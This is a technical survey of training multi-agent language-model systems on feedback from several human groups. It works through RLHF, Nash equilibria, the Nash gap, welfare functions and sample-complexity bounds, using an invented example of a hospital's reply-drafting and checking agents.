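# Aligning multi-agent language-model systems to several human groups: Nash equilibrium targets and the data they require

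## The setting: several agents, several groups and the games between them

Aligning a multi-agent system to several human groups means training a team of language models on feedback from people who disagree. The subject combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, with game theory and with social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Much of the work uses a Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, as the training target. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Whether training can find such an equilibrium depends heavily on which human judgements the developers have collected.

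### Two agents and two groups

Some health systems, for example, now use a language model to draft clinicians' replies to messages that patients send through secure web portals. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for such drafts. The checker is a team of language-model evaluators that read the draft, look at up to five similar exchanges from Stanford Health Care's archive and sort any errors under 59 codes. On 100 drafts that a physician also reviewed, the checker's codes matched the physician's exactly for 50, compared with 33 when it worked without the archive. We treat the drafting model as one agent and the checker as another. An agent here is a single policy, meaning a rule, possibly randomised, that turns what the agent has seen into what it does next.

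Chen and colleagues steered their checker with prompts. A hospital that wanted to train both agents on people's judgements would have to decide whose to use, and some evidence suggests that the choice matters. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), six clinicians rated AI replies for information quality and empathy, and 30 laypeople rated their satisfaction with them. The laypeople were most satisfied with the answers to cardiology questions, while the clinicians rated the endocrinology answers highest. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the two groups were asked to judge different things and the laypeople had not written the messages themselves. Patients' views also depend on whether they are told that an AI wrote the reply. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses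 to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), most of the 1,455 people surveyed were satisfied whoever wrote the reply. On average they liked the AI's replies slightly better (by 0.30 points on a five-point scale), but disclosing the AI's authorship reversed this preference. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

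The example has two agents and two groups, but the two numbers are independent. A hospital could run a single drafting model and still have to satisfy both patients and clinicians, or it could run five agents and listen only to clinicians. A group means a persistent source of preferences, whether one person or many; the literature also uses "party", "stakeholder" and "subpopulation". Most of the theory covers either many agents with one source of feedback each, or one policy that has to serve many groups.

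### How agents answer to groups

The most direct arrangement gives each agent its own group's reward, where a reward is a number that scores how good an outcome is. The drafting agent would learn from patients and the checking agent from clinicians. The two agents then have different goals, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does, which is the kind of situation game theory describes. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this setting, with one label per agent for every comparison in its data. The mathematics doesn't depend on who supplies the labels, so each agent's labels can come from a separate group, but they don't have to.

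Alternatively, the developers can combine the groups' rewards into one objective and give it to every agent. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) writes the cooperative case as maximising W = f(u₁, …, u_N), where each u is one agent's utility and f is often a weighted sum. Replacing the agents' utilities with the groups' values gives the shared objective. The agents then have no conflict and only need to coordinate, but the groups still conflict over the welfare function f, which somebody has to choose. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes that choice explicit for a single policy by learning each group's reward separately and then combining the rewards. Leaving f implicit also causes a practical problem. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) studies one agent that must write a joint response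 for several people, and finds that a language-model judge asked for an overall score weights those people differently from one call to the next.

Two proposals fall between these arrangements. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own expert and reward model, then adds the learned rewards into one team objective. The method assumes that the task has a true global reward, and each expert judges how well one agent contributes to the common goal. The experts are therefore dividing up the work of evaluation, and the method would not fit patients and clinicians who really disagree. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) starts from conflicting stakeholders. Each stakeholder gets an agent, each agent proposes a ranked list of recommendations, and a voting rule merges the lists. This combines the agents'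 outputs but leaves their objectives unchanged. The proposal is a conceptual framework, without experiments so far.

An agent can also choose for itself which groups to serve. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's strategy as a set of weights over human subpopulations, and the agent responds like a weighted mixture of models trained on each one. In the paper's example, social media accounts compete for attention, and at equilibrium they may all ignore the same subpopulation. Letting agents choose their groups makes more sense when separate companies run the agents and nobody assigns audiences than it does for a hospital's drafting model.

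### From comparisons to rewards

All of these arrangements need a way to turn people's judgements into something a model can learn from. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use them to fit a reward model that scores responses. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. This penalty is called KL regularisation, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure the distance. RLHF is now one training stage among several, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can verify.

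Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that the person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Developers estimate the rewards by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. When the behaviour takes several steps, people compare trajectories, which are full records of states and actions, and the formula uses the sum of the rewards along each one.

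Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. This is harmless for a single group, but the product of two groups' rewards depends on where zero is set. Zhong and colleagues therefore fix the zero point by assumption, and they note that another choice could lead to a different best policy.

The formula also shows why labels should record the group they came from. Suppose patients favour reply A over reply B by a reward difference of 1, and clinicians favour B over A by the same amount. If equal numbers of labels from both groups are pooled, A wins half the time, just as it would if both groups were indifferent between the replies.

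### Markov games and the Nash gap

Once each agent has a reward, their interaction is a Markov game. At every step, all agents see the current state and choose actions. The state and the agents' joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Zhang and colleagues use the version that stops after a fixed number of steps, H. In the clinic, the state might hold the patient's message, the latest draft and the checker's comments, and H would allow one or two revisions. Agents in the model act simultaneously, but it can represent turn-taking by making waiting the only action available to an agent whose turn has not come.

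An agent's value, Vᵢ(π), is the total reward that agent i can expect when everyone follows the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ). Hold the other agents' policies fixed, written π₋ᵢ, and look for the policy that gives agent i the highest value. This is its best response. At a Nash equilibrium every agent is already playing a best response. The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from that condition:

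Nash gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

Each bracket is the most one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, which Hao and colleagues call the deviation gain. No bracket can be negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy, so the gap, which is the sum of the brackets, is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues call π an ε-Nash equilibrium when the gap is at most ε. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same setting, applies the tolerance to each agent separately, so with n agents a tolerance of α allows a gap of up to nα.

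A one-step game with invented numbers shows what the gap does and does not measure. The drafting agent writes either a cautious or an expansive reply, and the checking agent checks it either lightly or strictly. Each cell gives the value to patients, then to clinicians.

| | Light check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious draft | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Expansive draft | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Patients like expansive replies but dislike the delay from strict checks, while clinicians like strict checks but dislike cleaning up after expansive replies. Suppose the drafting agent receives the patients' reward, the checking agent receives the clinicians' reward, and they start with a cautious draft and a light check. Each agent can raise its reward from 3 to 4 by changing its own action, the drafting agent by switching to an expansive draft and the checking agent by switching to a strict check, so the Nash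 gap is 1 + 1 = 2. The game's only equilibrium is an expansive draft with a strict check, where the gap is zero because neither agent can gain by switching alone.

It is also worse for both groups, who get 2 each where they could have had 3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and an algorithm that drove the Nash gap to zero would reach this outcome. A small gap means a joint policy is stable, but how good the policy is for anyone depends on the rewards the agents were given. If both agents instead receive the average of the two groups' values, the cautious draft with the light check becomes the only equilibrium.

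Real systems have far too many possible texts to list in a table like this, and computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general even when the rewards are known. Some results therefore use a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, a looser condition that allows the agents to coordinate their actions.

### Preference games and Nash welfare

The name "Nash" turns up in two other places in this literature, and neither involves a team of agents.

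One is the preference game. Scores are numbers, so a reward model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A population can have such a cycle even when each person in it is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore drop the reward model and learn the preference probability itself: given a prompt and two responses, how likely is a randomly chosen person to prefer one to the other? They then set up a game between two candidate policies. The first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response, and the second player's payoff is one minus that. The target is

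π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

or in words, the policy that does best against its strongest rival. The game treats both players alike, so each can guarantee itself one half and neither can guarantee more. A policy that solves the problem is therefore preferred at least half the time against every alternative, and Zhong and colleagues use the older name for it, a von Neumann winner. With a KL penalty added, the equilibrium is also unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out.

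This is a Nash equilibrium in the strict sense, but the players are rival versions of one model. The opponent exists only during training, and the developers deploy a single policy. Disagreement between groups enters the game through the "randomly chosen person", whose preferences are an average of everyone's. In the clinic, a preference game could produce a better drafting agent, but it would not settle how that agent and the checker should behave towards each other.

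Nash welfare, unlike Nash equilibrium, is a formula for combining the groups' values and involves no players or deviations. It is the geometric mean of those values, (V₁ × … × V_M)^(1/M) for M groups, and is named after John Nash because of his work on bargaining. In the clinic table, the cautious draft with the light check has a Nash welfare of 3. The other three cells each have a Nash welfare of 2, because their values multiply to 4 (1 × 4, 4 × 1 and 2 × 2). If both agents receive Nash welfare as their shared reward, the cautious draft with the light check is an equilibrium, but so is the expansive draft with the strict check, because the score stays at 2 if either agent changes its choice alone. An outcome can therefore be a Nash equilibrium of a game whose reward is Nash welfare without maximising Nash welfare.

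### Offline data, and where the field stands

Most of the theory on learning these objects assumes offline data, meaning a fixed set of comparisons collected before training. Zhong and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that careful human feedback is slow and expensive to gather. In the multi-agent version, each record contains two trajectories and a label from every agent's evaluator, but not the rewards.

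Existing archives rarely look like that. Chen and colleagues assembled 146,681 sets of a patient's message, a model's draft and the clinician's edited reply. One could read each edit as the clinician's preference for the final version over the draft, which would supply the clinicians' label. The data lack the patients' label and any record of what a different checker would have done with the same drafts. The missing record matters because finding an equilibrium depends heavily on which departures from it the data cover.

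Sample complexity is the number of samples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. For a single agent, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, count a policy as accurate enough if its value is at most ε below the best achievable. With several agents there is usually no single best value, so accuracy is measured by the Nash gap instead. Nika and colleagues prove bounds on this gap that contain a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving that term takes four times as many comparisons.

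Work on the multi-group case came slightly earlier than work on the multi-agent case. Zhong and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper in March 2024 and have since revised it substantially. They describe it as "among the first theoretical studies" of the problem and name two other research teams who were working on mixed preferences at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues followed in September 2024, saying that they "initiate the study" of the multi-agent case. They define the task as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game (one in which the agents' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide) from offline preferences alone. In 2026, Nika and colleagues still called research on the multi-agent case "remarkably limited".

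If patients and clinicians in the clinic each judged both agents, there would be four rewards to learn. Neither line of work covers this case. Zhang and colleagues allow one reward per agent, and Zhong and colleagues allow one per group but train only a single policy.

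## Learning what each group prefers and combining the groups into one objective

A policy that serves several groups needs an estimate of what each group wants and a rule for trading off their preferences. Zhong and colleagues treat these as separate tasks and use a small example to explain why. Half of a population assigns responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, while the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Response B is the natural compromise because everyone receives ½, whereas A or C would leave half the population with nothing.

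Developers cannot learn from pooled comparisons that response B gives ½ to both halves, because the halves' opposite preferences cancel out and every pair of responses splits evenly. A single reward model therefore gives all three responses the same reward, apart from chance variation in the labels, so chance determines which one ranks first. Collecting more pooled labels does not help, but if every label records its group, developers can fit one reward model for each half and see what B gives to each.

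Even then, B is preferred only under some rules for combining the groups. The average reward is ½ for all three responses, so maximising the average does not favour B. Maximising either the reward of the worse-off half or Nash welfare does favour B, because A and C score 0 on both measures. Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each half an average reward of ½, but Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies when they work with rewards.

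Pooling also weights each group by the number of labels it supplies. If clinicians supply twice as many comparisons as patients, the pooled reward favours clinicians, even though nobody chose that. Reweighting the labels fixes the imbalance but does not recover the compromise, because the two halves in the example already had equal weight.

All of this theory covers a single policy aligned to many groups. A team of agents that see the same state can count as one policy choosing a joint action, but the guarantees then cover only the team's joint behaviour, not what any one agent could gain by deviating.

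### Estimating the rewards together

Zhong and colleagues start from a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), that describes a prompt s together with a response a. In practice these features could come from the last internal layer of a pretrained model. Group m's reward is linear in them:

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀

Here θ_m holds the group's weights on the features, and C₀ is a constant shared by all groups. Each θ_m equals U α_m, where U is a d × r matrix common to all groups, α_m is a list of r numbers belonging to group m, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 1000 and r = 5, only five directions in the feature space affect anyone's reward (perhaps something like accuracy, warmth or length), and the groups differ in how they weigh them. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so the method has to learn U as well.

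The method estimates U and the α's by joint maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make all the recorded labels most probable. Patients' labels help estimate U, which in turn helps estimate the clinicians' reward, but each group keeps its own α. The method then builds a confidence set around each group's estimate, containing every θ_m that is plausible given the data. The set is narrower in directions where the group's comparisons varied more.

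The guarantee needs several assumptions besides the linear model and labels that record their group. The groups' α's must spread over all r directions, which is impossible with fewer than r groups. The comparisons must vary in every direction of the feature space. Each group must also supply n comparisons, with n well above d + log(M/δ), where M is the number of groups and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's estimate satisfies

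‖θ̂_m − θ_m‖² ≲ (1/n) · ( r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ) )

The left side is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences over that group's comparisons, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The middle term is mostly the error from learning U, which the M groups share. The last term comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for all the groups at once.

### When sharing helps

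If developers fit each group separately, the squared error is of order d/n. Joint estimation improves on that bound only if the middle term is smaller than d, which requires the number of groups, M, to be well above r² log d. With d = 1000 and r = 5, this threshold is 25 × 6.9, or about 170 groups, but the calculation ignores constants, so the real threshold could easily be several times higher or lower. With 1000 groups, the bound for joint estimation is about a fifth of the bound for separate estimation. With ten groups, it is about 17 times as large, so it gives no reason to expect a gain.

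By this bound, two groups, such as patients and clinicians, gain nothing from joint estimation. If r = 2, any pair of reward vectors fits the shared structure, so joint estimation is equivalent to separate estimation. If r = 1, one group's weights must be a multiple of the other's, and the threshold is still log 1000, or about 7 groups.

The bound is probably too cautious, though. An intermediate step in the proof bounds the error averaged over groups, and its threshold is only r log d, or about 35 groups in the same example. Guaranteeing the error for each individual group raises the threshold by a factor of r. A simulation by Zhong and colleagues also suggests that the main bound is too cautious. It has 24 groups, d = 24 and r = 3, so r² log d is about 29 and the main bound predicts no benefit from joint estimation. Joint estimation still had an average error of 0.399, against 0.622 for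 separate estimation, when the smallest groups supplied 150 comparisons each, and 0.119 against 0.225 when they supplied 3000. This fits the intermediate bound, whose threshold here is about 10 groups.

The requirement that n be well above d is a bigger problem, because the theorem applies only when every group has many more comparisons than there are features, while sharing is most attractive when a group has few labels. With 1000 features and 170 groups, the theorem requires at least several hundred thousand comparisons in total.

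Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, independently analysed nearly the same estimator. They treat each person as a separate source of preferences and allow the shared part to be a general function, such as a neural network, instead of a matrix. When the shared part is a matrix, their bound has the same r² and d r²/M terms up to logarithmic factors, so the threshold is about the same. They also cover adding a person after training, where developers freeze the shared part and fit only the newcomer's r weights. A hospital could do this to add pharmacists later.

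### Choosing a welfare function

Once developers have an estimate of V_m(π), the value of policy π to group m, they need a welfare function to turn M values into one. Zhong and colleagues study three:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average, (V₁ + … + V_M)/M.
- Egalitarian welfare is the lowest value, min V_m.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the values.

All three are power means, with exponents of 1, minus infinity and 0 respectively. A lower exponent puts more weight on the groups that are doing badly. In the invented example below, patients like detail, clinicians dislike having to check it, and each welfare function is highest for a different reply.

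| Reply | Patients | Clinicians | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 9 | 1 | **5** | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | **4.24** | 3 |
| Brief | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The choice also depends on who counts as a group. Suppose the hospital splits the clinicians into doctors and nurses with identical rewards. Nash welfare is now highest for the brief reply (4, against 3.78 for the moderate one), and the utilitarian average no longer favours the detailed reply. Egalitarian welfare stays the same because duplicating a group doesn't change the minimum. Zhong and colleagues give every group equal weight and take the list of groups as given, so whoever sets up the training has to decide who counts as a group.

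Nash welfare also depends on the constant C₀, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 10 to every entry in the table gives the detailed reply a Nash welfare of 14.46 and the moderate one 14.42, so the choice switches to the detailed reply. Subtracting 2.5 instead gives the detailed reply a negative value for clinicians, which rules it out, and the brief reply then has a higher Nash welfare than the moderate one, 1.5 compared with 1.32.

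The first switch illustrates how Nash welfare ranks policies more like the utilitarian average as C₀ grows. Zhong and colleagues require C₀ to be large enough to keep every reward the model allows positive. The most negative reward the model allows may be far below any that occurs, so this requirement can raise C₀ and weaken the protection for badly served groups that motivates using Nash welfare.

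Nash welfare has the advantage that it does not depend on scale, so multiplying one group's whole reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model gives smaller reward differences to a group whose members answer less consistently, which makes that group count for less in a utilitarian average. Nash welfare with a fixed C₀ only partly protects against this, because inconsistent answers shrink θ_m but not C₀.

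A variant from bargaining theory avoids both problems by multiplying the groups' gains over a baseline. Gains are differences in reward, so comparisons can reveal them, and C₀ cancels. Someone still has to choose the baseline, but this choice is more concrete than choosing a value for C₀. A hospital, for example, could use the replies that clinicians write unaided. Zhong and colleagues describe this variant, but their guarantees are for the version with a fixed C₀. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) makes a related assumption, that a known base policy has the same known expected reward on every objective.

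Park and colleagues combine rewards with a different formula:

Agg_α(r₁, …, r_N) = (1/α) · log( (1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ) )

The formula becomes the average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity. Adding the same constant to every group's reward adds that constant to every reply's combined score, so the choice stays the same. In the table, α = −0.1 gives 4.22 for the detailed reply, 4.39 for the moderate one and 4 for the brief one. Adding 10 to every entry would still leave the moderate reply with the highest score.

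This solves only half of the problem, because comparisons also cannot reveal a constant that differs between groups. Adding 10 to the patients' rewards alone makes the brief reply score higher under the same formula, by 7.80 to 7.52. Egalitarian welfare has the same weakness. The utilitarian average is the only one of these rules that ranks policies the same way whatever constant each group's reward contains, but it also gives the least protection to a group that does badly.

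The formula also differs from the three welfare functions in the order of its steps. Park and colleagues combine the groups' rewards for each response and then average over responses, whereas Zhong and colleagues average first and then combine. In the opening example with α = −1, response B scores 0.5 and a coin toss between A and C scores 0.38, but the two would tie under Nash or egalitarian welfare. Developers should therefore combine first if they want every reply to be a compromise, but they can average first if they accept that some replies will favor patients and others clinicians.

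### From estimated rewards to a policy

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare would be risky, because a response that the data barely cover can look good by accident. Zhong and colleagues therefore score each policy by its lowest welfare over all the rewards in the confidence sets, and select the policy with the highest such score. This is pessimism. In symbols,

π̂ = arg max over π of min over (θ₁, …, θ_M) in the confidence sets of W(V₁(π), …, V_M(π))

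where W is the welfare function. For all three welfare functions the minimum is easy to find, since each one rises or stays level when any group's value rises. The method just computes each group's worst plausible value and combines the results.

Compared with the best deterministic policy π*, the chosen policy loses welfare of at most the order of

C* · √[ (1/n) · ( r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ) ) ]

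The square root is the estimation error from before. The factor C* is a coverage coefficient, equal to the largest value over groups of ‖Σ_m^(−1/2) E[φ(s, π*(s))]‖, where Σ_m records how much group m's comparisons varied in each direction. Suppose the best policy's responses average one unit on a single feature and zero on the others, and only one comparison in 100 varies that feature, also by one unit. Then C* is 10, compared with 1 if every comparison varied the feature. The bound is therefore ten times larger, and restoring the original accuracy takes 100 times as many comparisons. Because C* is a maximum over groups, the group with the worst coverage determines its value for all groups.

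The data need to cover the best policy, π*, but not other policies. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true welfare. The selected policy has at least as high a pessimistic score as π*, so its welfare falls short of π*'s by at most the gap between π*'s true welfare and its pessimistic score. That gap is small if the comparisons cover what π* does. Games between agents require wider coverage.

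The same bound holds for all three welfare functions, so limited data is not a reason to prefer one over another. For Nash welfare, the hidden constant grows as any group's value approaches zero, because a geometric mean is very sensitive to values near zero. A larger C₀ reduces the constant but makes Nash welfare more like the average.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound: when the coverage coefficient can be as large as C, every method has some problem on which it loses at least the order of C√(r/n), provided that r > 6, C ≥ 2 and n is at least of order rC². With many groups, the upper bound is about C·r/√n, which is √r times larger. The proof of the lower bound uses M identical groups with identical datasets, down to the individual labels, so additional groups contribute no information. The bound therefore shows that the dependence on r/n is unavoidable, but it reveals little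 about how hard it is to learn from groups that disagree.

A policy that exactly maximises Nash welfare is Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative makes one group better off without making another worse off. The learned policy is approximately Pareto efficient, in that no other deterministic policy raises some group's value by a factor of 1 + τ while keeping every group at least as well off. Here τ is at most of the order of M times the bound above. Because of this factor of M, once the r² term dominates, doubling the number of groups requires four times as many comparisons per group to keep τ the same. The values also include the offset C₀, so when C₀ is large, a small percentage change in value can be a large part of what the groups disagree about.

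The simulation tested the whole procedure on 24 groups in three clusters of eight, using three prompts and nine responses. Each cluster strongly favoured a particular response, and one further response was moderately good for everyone. The smallest groups supplied between 150 and 3000 comparisons, and the others supplied twice as many. The pessimistic method had a smaller Nash-welfare loss than the alternatives at every sample size. Separate reward models improved with more data but still had a larger loss. Pooling left a substantial loss however many comparisons it used, whether it weighted every comparison equally or every group equally. The pessimistic method's policies also achieved higher utilitarian and egalitarian welfare than those from pooling with equally weighted comparisons, although the method optimised neither.

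With the rewards used in the simulation, the policy with the highest Nash welfare uses a different cluster's favourite response on each of the three prompts and never uses the moderately good response. It can do this because the objective averages over prompts before combining the groups. The utilitarian optimum uses the first cluster's favourite on all three prompts.

The simulation has some limits as evidence. The alternatives did not use pessimism, so the policy results do not show how much of the benefit came from pessimism and how much from shared estimation. The theory gives the size of the confidence sets only up to a constant. Zhong and colleagues checked the constant by measuring how often the sets contained the true rewards, which a developer working with real people would not know. The simulation also compared all 729 possible policies directly, which nobody can do with a language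 model. The paper suggests gradient methods for larger problems but does not test them.

The approach extends to multi-step tasks if the groups compare whole trajectories and the transition probabilities are known. If preferences are cyclic, so that no reward fits them, Zhong and colleagues use a pessimistic von Neumann winner instead.

### When one group supplies few labels

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies egalitarian welfare to language models by fitting a separate reward model for each group and training the policy for whichever group is doing worst. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out that this method optimises for a badly estimated reward when the worst-off group is also a small minority in the data. When they repeated an earlier experiment on film reviews, the minority's scores came close to the majority's only once the minority supplied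 about 20% of the data.

Their alternative keeps the max-min objective but uses a reward model with a shared layer and a separate output for each group. In the linear version, θ_u = B w_u, where B is common to all groups and w_u contains group u's mixing weights. Zhong and colleagues use a similar structure.

The theory behind it is less convincing. Mukherjee and colleagues bound every group's error by a quantity that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, regardless of which group supplied them. This cannot be right for a group with one label out of a million, because one label is not enough to learn how the group weighs the shared features. The proof wrongly treats the groups' errors as one common vector. The method's pessimistic penalty depends on the same quantity, so it would be too small for the groups the method is meant to help.

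According to a second result, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal distribution of responses is the most random. Adding a constant to one group's reward leaves that distribution unchanged but can change which group is worst off, so the result requires some assumption about the zero point of each group's reward scale.

The experiments do not depend on these proofs. For the film reviews, the majority preferred concise text, and the minority preferred text that was positive (70% of its score) and concise (30%). For school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority otherwise preferred brevity, and the minority preferred step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style. Scoring formulas and trained models, not people, generated all the preferences. The table gives the minority's average score, and the last row gives that score for a max-min policy with the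 true rewards.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On the reviews, the shared layer helped at every minority share. On the mathematics problems, it helped when the minority was small, but plain max-min did better at 15% and 20%. Some of these results are hard to attribute to the amount of data, because the minority's score under plain max-min fell when its share rose from 1% to 5%, and its score with the shared layer was lower at 20% than at 1%. Differences between training runs probably explain part of this.

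Sharing helps two groups despite the threshold of 170, and neither the bound from Zhong and colleagues nor the linear theory explains the gain. The bound uses the size of the smallest group for n, so additional data from a large majority does not tighten it, even when the majority cares about some of the same things. In the linear theory, with two groups, a shared layer of width 2 (for the reviews) or 16 (for the mathematics problems) does not restrict the pair of reward vectors. The benefit presumably comes from how the network trains, which makes it harder to predict when it will appear elsewhere.

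### Several policies, or weights that change

Developers can avoid some of the trade-offs by training more than one policy. Park and colleagues give each person a policy based on that person's own estimated reward or, to train fewer policies, sort people into K clusters and train one policy per cluster. The clustering algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting the models. Developers therefore don't need to know the groups in advance, as they do with the method of Zhong and colleagues.

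More clusters fit each person better but leave less data for each model, and the bound that Park and colleagues prove has a term for each effect. The limited-data term falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for the individual policies. The clustered version does not use pessimism, because the confidence sets would have to allow for every possible assignment of people to clusters. Clustering would suit a hospital that wanted to send different styles of reply to different patients, but it would not settle a disagreement between patients and clinicians over a reply that both have to read.

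When a single policy has to serve everyone, a practical problem is that changing the welfare function means training again. Xiong and Singh address this with a different model of disagreement. There are m objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, and everyone agrees on how well a response does on each. The groups differ in how much weight they give to each objective and in how strongly they object to a low score on any one of them. Each group's requirements define a target set, which contains every combination of expected scores that the group would accept:

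W = { z ≥ 0 : (Σ αᵢ zᵢ^p)^(1/p) ≥ c }

In this expression, z lists the scores, the α's are the group's weights, p ≤ 1 controls the aversion to low scores, and c is the level the group requires. Training then moves the policy's expected scores, less a KL penalty, towards the set of acceptable scores. Each step maximises an ordinary weighted sum, even though the welfare function is not linear. For example, if the current scores are 4 and 1 and a group requires at least 3 on both, the nearest acceptable point is (4, 3), so the next step puts all the weight on the second objective.

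The advantage of a weighted sum is that developers who already have a model tuned to each objective can combine the models without further training, because the best policy for the sum has probabilities proportional to π₁^α₁ × … × π_m^α_m. For several groups, Xiong and Singh offer two goals. The first, "consensus", minimises the distance to the scores that all groups would accept. The second minimises a weighted combination of each group's squared distance from its own target set.

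The results depend on the required levels. If c is too low, many policies reach the target and the method does not distinguish between them. If c is the highest level that any policy can reach, a policy that reaches it also maximises the original welfare function, but developers do not know that level in advance. The model of disagreement also has to match how the groups actually disagree. It would suit patients and clinicians who agree on which replies are accurate and which are quick to read, and disagree only about which quality matters more. If they disagree about what counts as a good tone, each group needs its own reward for tone, which developers have to learn separately.

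## Nash equilibrium between agents as the training target

Combining the groups' rewards into one objective requires developers to choose a welfare function. They can put off that choice by keeping the rewards separate, giving each agent its own, and training the team towards a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues take this approach, and the theory covers many agents, each with one source of feedback.

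### One reward per agent

Each comparison of two joint trajectories, τ and τ′, carries one label per agent, and agent i's label follows the Bradley–Terry model with that agent's own reward:

P(label i favours τ) = σ( Σₕ rᵢ(sₕ, aₕ) − Σₕ rᵢ(s′ₕ, a′ₕ) )

Here aₕ is the joint action at step h, so an agent's reward can depend on what the other agents do. For example, if patients label for the drafting agent, their labels can reflect how long the checking agent delayed the reply. The rewards are all linear in the same features, but each agent has its own weights. The target is a joint policy with a small Nash gap, in which agents may randomise, but only independently of one another.

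The Nash gap requires less of the comparisons than a welfare function does, because nobody has to decide how much patient satisfaction is worth a given amount of clinician satisfaction. Adding a constant to one agent's reward doesn't change the gap, since each bracket is a difference between two values for the same agent. Multiplying one agent's reward by 10 makes its bracket ten times larger but doesn't change the set of equilibria.

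The main argument for training towards a Nash equilibrium is stability. When agents have different rewards, usually no joint policy is best for all of them, so "maximise the reward" does not define a target. A finite game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, though, where no agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy. At any other joint policy, at least one agent could gain from such a change, so further training could pull the team away.

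An equilibrium also gives each agent at least the payoff it can secure whatever the others do, though that payoff can be low. For example, an agent that can secure 0.3 for its group gets at least 0.3 at every equilibrium, because otherwise it would gain by switching to the policy that secures 0.3.

### When each agent serves one group

Suppose two agents book time from the same clinic diary, one for patients and the other for clinicians' other work. Each agent can share the good slots or try to get as many as possible. The values below are invented, with the patients' value listed first and the clinicians' second.

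| | Clinicians' agent shares | Clinicians' agent pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' agent shares | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 1 |
| Patients' agent pushes | 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game between the drafting and checking agents. An agent gains 0.3 by pushing if the other shares and 0.2 if the other pushes, so the only equilibrium is for both to push, which gives each group 0.3. If both shared, each group would get 0.7, but the Nash gap would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

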